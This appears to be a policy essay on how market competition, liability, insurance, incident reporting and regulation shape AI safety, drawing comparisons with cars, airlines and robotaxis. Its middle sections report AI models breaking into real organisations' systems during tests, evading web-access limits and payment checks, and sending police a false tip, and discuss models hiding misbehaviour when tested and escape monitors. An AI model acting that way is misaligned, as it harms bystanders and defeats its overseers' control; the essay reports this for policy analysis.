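AI resembles the car market when a company that sells a faulty product loses money or customers but its careful rivals don't. A carmaker can strengthen its cars without delaying a launch, and it then avoids bad ratings even if other carmakers do nothing. Under much the same assumptions about AI, Tsoy finds that competition can lead companies to spend more on safety than they would collectively prefer.

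AI development becomes a race when the first company to finish takes most of the reward and a catastrophe would hurt careful and careless companies alike. Under the incentive condition, a company counts only the losses that its own care would prevent. If a rival will cause the catastrophe anyway, a company that holds back prevents none of those losses, however large, and gives up its chance at the reward.

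Competition can improve one kind of safety at a company while weakening another. A developer may make its coding assistant more honest because customers would leave if it lied about its work, but shorten its tests for catastrophic risks because it expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model within weeks.

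## Features frontier AI shares with these markets and features it lacks

In industries where safety and competition increased together, other factors usually helped. Car buyers were choosing protection for themselves, pilots risked their own lives if a plane was unsafe, and regulators could ground unsafe aircraft. Frontier AI has some of these advantages, but they often apply to only one kind of harm.

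| Condition | Cars | US airlines | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer is the person at risk | Yes for occupants, no for pedestrians | Yes, and the crew share the danger | Only when the product fails its own user |
| Small failures are common enough to learn from | Yes | Yes | Yes, but they may not predict a catastrophe |
| Victims can trace harm to a company that pays | Partly, since drivers cause many crashes | Usually, after an investigation | Often not, and the law is unsettled |
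| A legal floor stops the worst firms undercutting the rest | Yes, though India had no crash test until 2017 | Yes | Mostly duties to plan and report |
| Rivals pool incident data | Governments collect crash records | Yes | Very little |
| Products change slowly enough to test | Yes, about every five years | Yes | No |
| A company can survive coming second | Yes | Yes | So far |
| Safer products are also better products | Partly | Mostly | For reliability, but rarely for misuse |

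### Buyers and victims

A person who chose a car with a five-star safety rating was protecting herself. Similarly, a business that uses an AI model for its accounts loses money if the model makes mistakes, and it can switch to a rival. But many of AI's harms fall on other people, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its example is a sexual image that someone makes with AI without the consent of the person it shows. The distress falls on the victim rather than on the person who made the image or the company that sold the tool.

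Customers may prefer a less safe product even when only they are at risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still did about as well on standard benchmarks, so a buyer who compared scores would have missed the problem. Some SUV buyers made a similar mistake in the early 2000s, when they assumed that larger vehicles were safer.

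### Liability

Liability gives a company a reason to protect strangers, but only if the victims can show who harmed them. Suppose an AI model contributes to $100 million of harm, victims can trace 20% of it to the model, and courts make the developer pay half of that. The developer expects to pay $10 million, so it would lose money on a $20 million safeguard that prevented all the harm.

Both percentages could be low for AI. One company may develop a model, another may build an app on it, and a third may use the app, so it is unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Victims also can't see most of what a developer did to manage the risk. The European Union proposed an AI liability directive but abandoned it in early 2025.

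Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more hopeful about existing law. In 1932 an American court found that a tugboat owner had breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not defend itself by saying its rivals skipped the same precaution, and courts might use voluntary safety standards to decide what counts as reasonable care. This would help victims who can prove what caused their loss, but connecting a developer's training methods to a cyberattack is much harder than connecting a missing radio to a lost cargo.

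Kierans and colleagues also suggest borrowing from nuclear power. A nuclear operator remains liable for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate, and a similar rule would give AI companies a stronger reason to prevent misuse. American law also caps nuclear operators' liability at the most insurance the industry can get. Kierans and colleagues think a cap could encourage AI companies to accept strict safety standards in return. But a cap lowers what a company expects to lose in the worst disasters, so the standards would have to make up for its weaker incentive to prevent them.

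### Insurers are backing away

Fire insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories, and car insurers still pay for IIHS crash tests. Both groups had to pay claims, so they could save money by preventing fires and crashes. With AI, many insurers are instead trying to avoid paying claims at all.

By September 2026, a standard clause excluding generative AI had reached thousands of general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by outsiders (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). A month earlier, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* had counted 2,369 records of such exclusions and found no standard regulated product to replace the lost cover. By November, the exclusions were spreading through professional liability policies too (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). Most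 insurers' policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). The head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

These policies cover businesses that use AI, so they are weak evidence of what a frontier developer would pay after an accident. They could improve safety or weaken it. A business that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has more reason to insist on a reliable model, but an insurer that excludes AI claims gains nothing by testing models or charging careless customers more.

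Insurers may be cautious about AI partly because so many products depend on the same few models. One fault could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, whereas car crashes mostly happen independently. Still, airlines became very safe even though their premiums mostly followed the whole industry's record, so AI could become safer without much help from insurers.

### Small failures and who reports them

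Airlines learned much from mistakes that killed nobody. AI developers can do this too, because their computers record what models do. In July 2026 Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet when it should not have. It found three in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic began the search in response to an incident at its rival OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

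The search missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August while preparing records for METR, the outside research group. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four break-ins to tests built by the same partner. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left Claude connected.

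Anthropic has since installed a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

In October, Anthropic published a report on less serious incidents, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around payment and digital-key requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said it had notified the agencies and that the effects were minimal.

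One of the people affected might dispute the description "minimal". On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police replied that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They also complained that Anthropic had not told them about the false tip for months, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026).

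Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures, but it chose what to search for, when to publish and how much detail to give. It left out the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An airline has much less control over what the public learns about a crash, because the NTSB investigates it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has played a role a little like the NTSB's. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI ran the test itself and had deliberately allowed internet access. It no longer allows this by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

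Counting small failures helps prevent large ones only if the two have similar causes. Hausman had to make that assumption about fires and meltdowns at nuclear plants. That assumption is harder to defend for AI, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. A model could stop causing minor incidents because it had become either safer or better at avoiding detection.

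### What the law requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The office is due to start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027.

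These duties are narrower than aviation's reporting system, which also covers minor errors. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so the false police tip would probably not have qualified. Bengio and colleagues caution that AI incident-reporting rules are too new for anyone to know how useful they will be.

### Antitrust limits on cooperation

American antitrust law may discourage AI companies from cooperating on safety. Leading developers have said they would want their rivals to stop development at the same time as they do. But the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a joint pause could look like an agreement to restrict output.

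Most other kinds of cooperation are legally safer. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition and automatically condemn only the most blatant schemes, such as price fixing. But companies may avoid even legal cooperation if they are unsure how regulators will react. In December 2024 the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have feared legal trouble over unreleased ones.

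Congress could remove much of this uncertainty. A 2015 law gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, and Felstead proposes a similar exemption for AI. He would also let companies agree to pause in response to specific dangers, for a limited time and under review.

Antitrust law can't fully explain why AI companies pool so little information about incidents. It doesn't stop a company from publishing its own failures, as Anthropic did. Airlines also compete under the Sherman Act, yet they have shared safety data for decades with government participation. AI companies probably also worry about lawsuits, bad publicity and giving away technical secrets.

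### Minimum standards and the pace of development

India's carmakers could sell cars with almost no crash protection until the law set a minimum. The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a legal minimum for frontier AI. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. But neither the EU nor California has set a pass mark like the one in a crash test, so companies still largely decide how much protection is enough.

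The EU's threshold may also become a poor guide to danger, because developers can now improve a model by letting it do more computing while it answers. A legal minimum in one country has limited reach, because companies can move to places with looser rules and people everywhere can download openly released models.

Carmakers redesign their cars on a five-year cycle, so testers can keep up. AI models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. A developer may replace a model before researchers know how it behaves in ordinary use. Faults are easier to fix in AI models than in cars, because a developer can correct them for every user at once, without a garage visit. It can't do that for an openly released model that people run on their own computers.

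OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another, and so far all have stayed in business. But Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will exceed $1 billion by 2027. A company that loses customers during a long safety test still has to raise that money for its next model. Felstead cites a RAND assessment that the market has some features of a natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve a market more cheaply than several, though others dispute this. The formal models of a race to AGI assume a much larger prize for coming first than any company has won so far.

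### Robotaxis

Robotaxis are the AI product most like a car or an airline. The passenger is at risk, the company owns the vehicle, and cameras record what happens. Competition should therefore be more likely to improve safety in robotaxis than in any other AI product.

Waymo, which provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides, had driven 200 million miles by February 2026 with two deaths. That is 1 death per 100 million miles, compared with 1.1 for all American traffic in 2025. Two deaths are too few to establish that Waymo is safer, since its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6 per 100 million miles. The national figure also covers many kinds of road where robotaxis rarely drive. Minor failures are more informative because they are more common. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year.

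Harming a stranger can have severe consequences for a robotaxi operator, as it did for Cruise, a General Motors company. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran her over, failed to detect that she was trapped underneath, and dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report. It lost its operating permit, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors eventually closed the company.

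As with the DC-10 and the 737 MAX, much of the penalty came through a regulator and fell on a company that investigators could easily identify. The threat of such a penalty also gives companies a reason to hide what happened. Aviation's independent investigations and protected error reports reduce this problem.

Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* argues that the rest of the industry failed to learn from Cruise. Eight months after a Cruise car dragged a person, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over and pushed the barrier along five parked vehicles. Pushing a barrier is far less serious than dragging a person, but both cars kept moving after a collision, and Bauranov found more examples in federal records. After an Air France jet crashed in 2009 because ice had disabled its speed sensors and the pilots reacted wrongly, regulators required new training for airline pilots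 around the world. NHTSA can order a company to recall a defective vehicle, but it can't order every robotaxi company to check for a rival's fault.

Robotaxi companies must report crashes, but not close calls or cases where a remote operator had to take over. Tesla's published incident summaries have the details blacked out. States also use permissive rules to compete for these companies, so regulators as well as firms can race to the bottom. Robotaxis therefore have most of the incentives that made airlines safer but lack the institutions that spread safety lessons.

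### How the incentives differ by type of risk

Competition is most likely to make AI products more reliable and secure when their failures hurt the people who buy them. Customers can compare products by their frequent mistakes, much as they compare cars by crash-test results. But they can't tell which product is less likely to have a rare failure, such as a serious data leak, just as airline passengers can't tell which airline is safer. For rare failures, independent tests and reporting rules matter more than customer choice.

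Incentives are worse for misuse because the customer may be the one causing the harm. Misuse can hurt bystanders, as heavy pickups can hurt pedestrians, but most pickup drivers don't intend to hit anyone. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models, or with other models they accessed through illegal resellers. The attacks affected organisations in several industries, which could become targets without buying an AI product.

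A careful developer gains little from stopping such an attacker, because the attacker can often use another model. Victims would also struggle to make the developer pay. The agency thought that ordinary security measures would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which suggests that potential victims can do a lot to protect themselves. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that AI lets companies find and fix software flaws "faster than ever". Competition could therefore improve the defensive tools sold to potential victims, even if it does little to make developers prevent misuse. Such tools would help less against a biological attack, because protecting people from a new disease is harder than updating software.

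Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests were mild examples of unwanted behaviour, and the incentives to fix such failures are fairly similar to those airlines face. The failures embarrass the company, investigators can study the records, and customers don't want an assistant that breaks into other people's computers. A catastrophe would be different because it could kill careful developers along with careless ones, whereas a careful airline's passengers don't die when a careless rival crashes. Sharing the danger might therefore not deter careful developers from racing, as in Tan's model.

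### Whether the missing conditions can be built

The older industries also lacked good safety incentives at first. Nobody published crash-test ratings until Congress asked for comparative information. In the 1920s, stunt pilots opposed federal licensing, but aircraft manufacturers wanted it because people who associated flying with death would not buy tickets. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, and by Bauranov's figures the fatal accident rate in the 1930s was about a tenth of the 1920s rate, though new aircraft must have helped too.

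Governments could create several of the conditions that AI lacks. They could require companies to report near misses, let independent investigators examine serious failures, set minimum protections against misuse and clarify who pays for harm. This should be easier than coordinating hundreds of airlines because there are few frontier developers. Slowing development or reducing the advantage of coming first would be harder, because that would probably require several countries to act together.

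The objection is that many people died before the older industries built these protections. Stunt flying killed 85 people in 1923 alone. Congress created the agency that became today's FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) followed a series of crashes that killed 841 people. Even after federal regulation began, the fatal accident rate took about 20 years to fall by a factor of ten, and another 20 to fall by the same factor again.

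Governments have sometimes acted before a disaster. Congress created the nuclear liability scheme in 1957, when commercial nuclear power was only beginning, and Britain hired more nuclear inspectors before it privatised its plants. The EU's reporting rules and AISI's tests also came before any AI catastrophe. But acting early means acting on weaker evidence, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A rule written too soon may target the wrong danger, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Governments can correct a bad rule on unreliable products after a few damaging failures, but they might not get that chance after a loss of control that harmed everyone at once.
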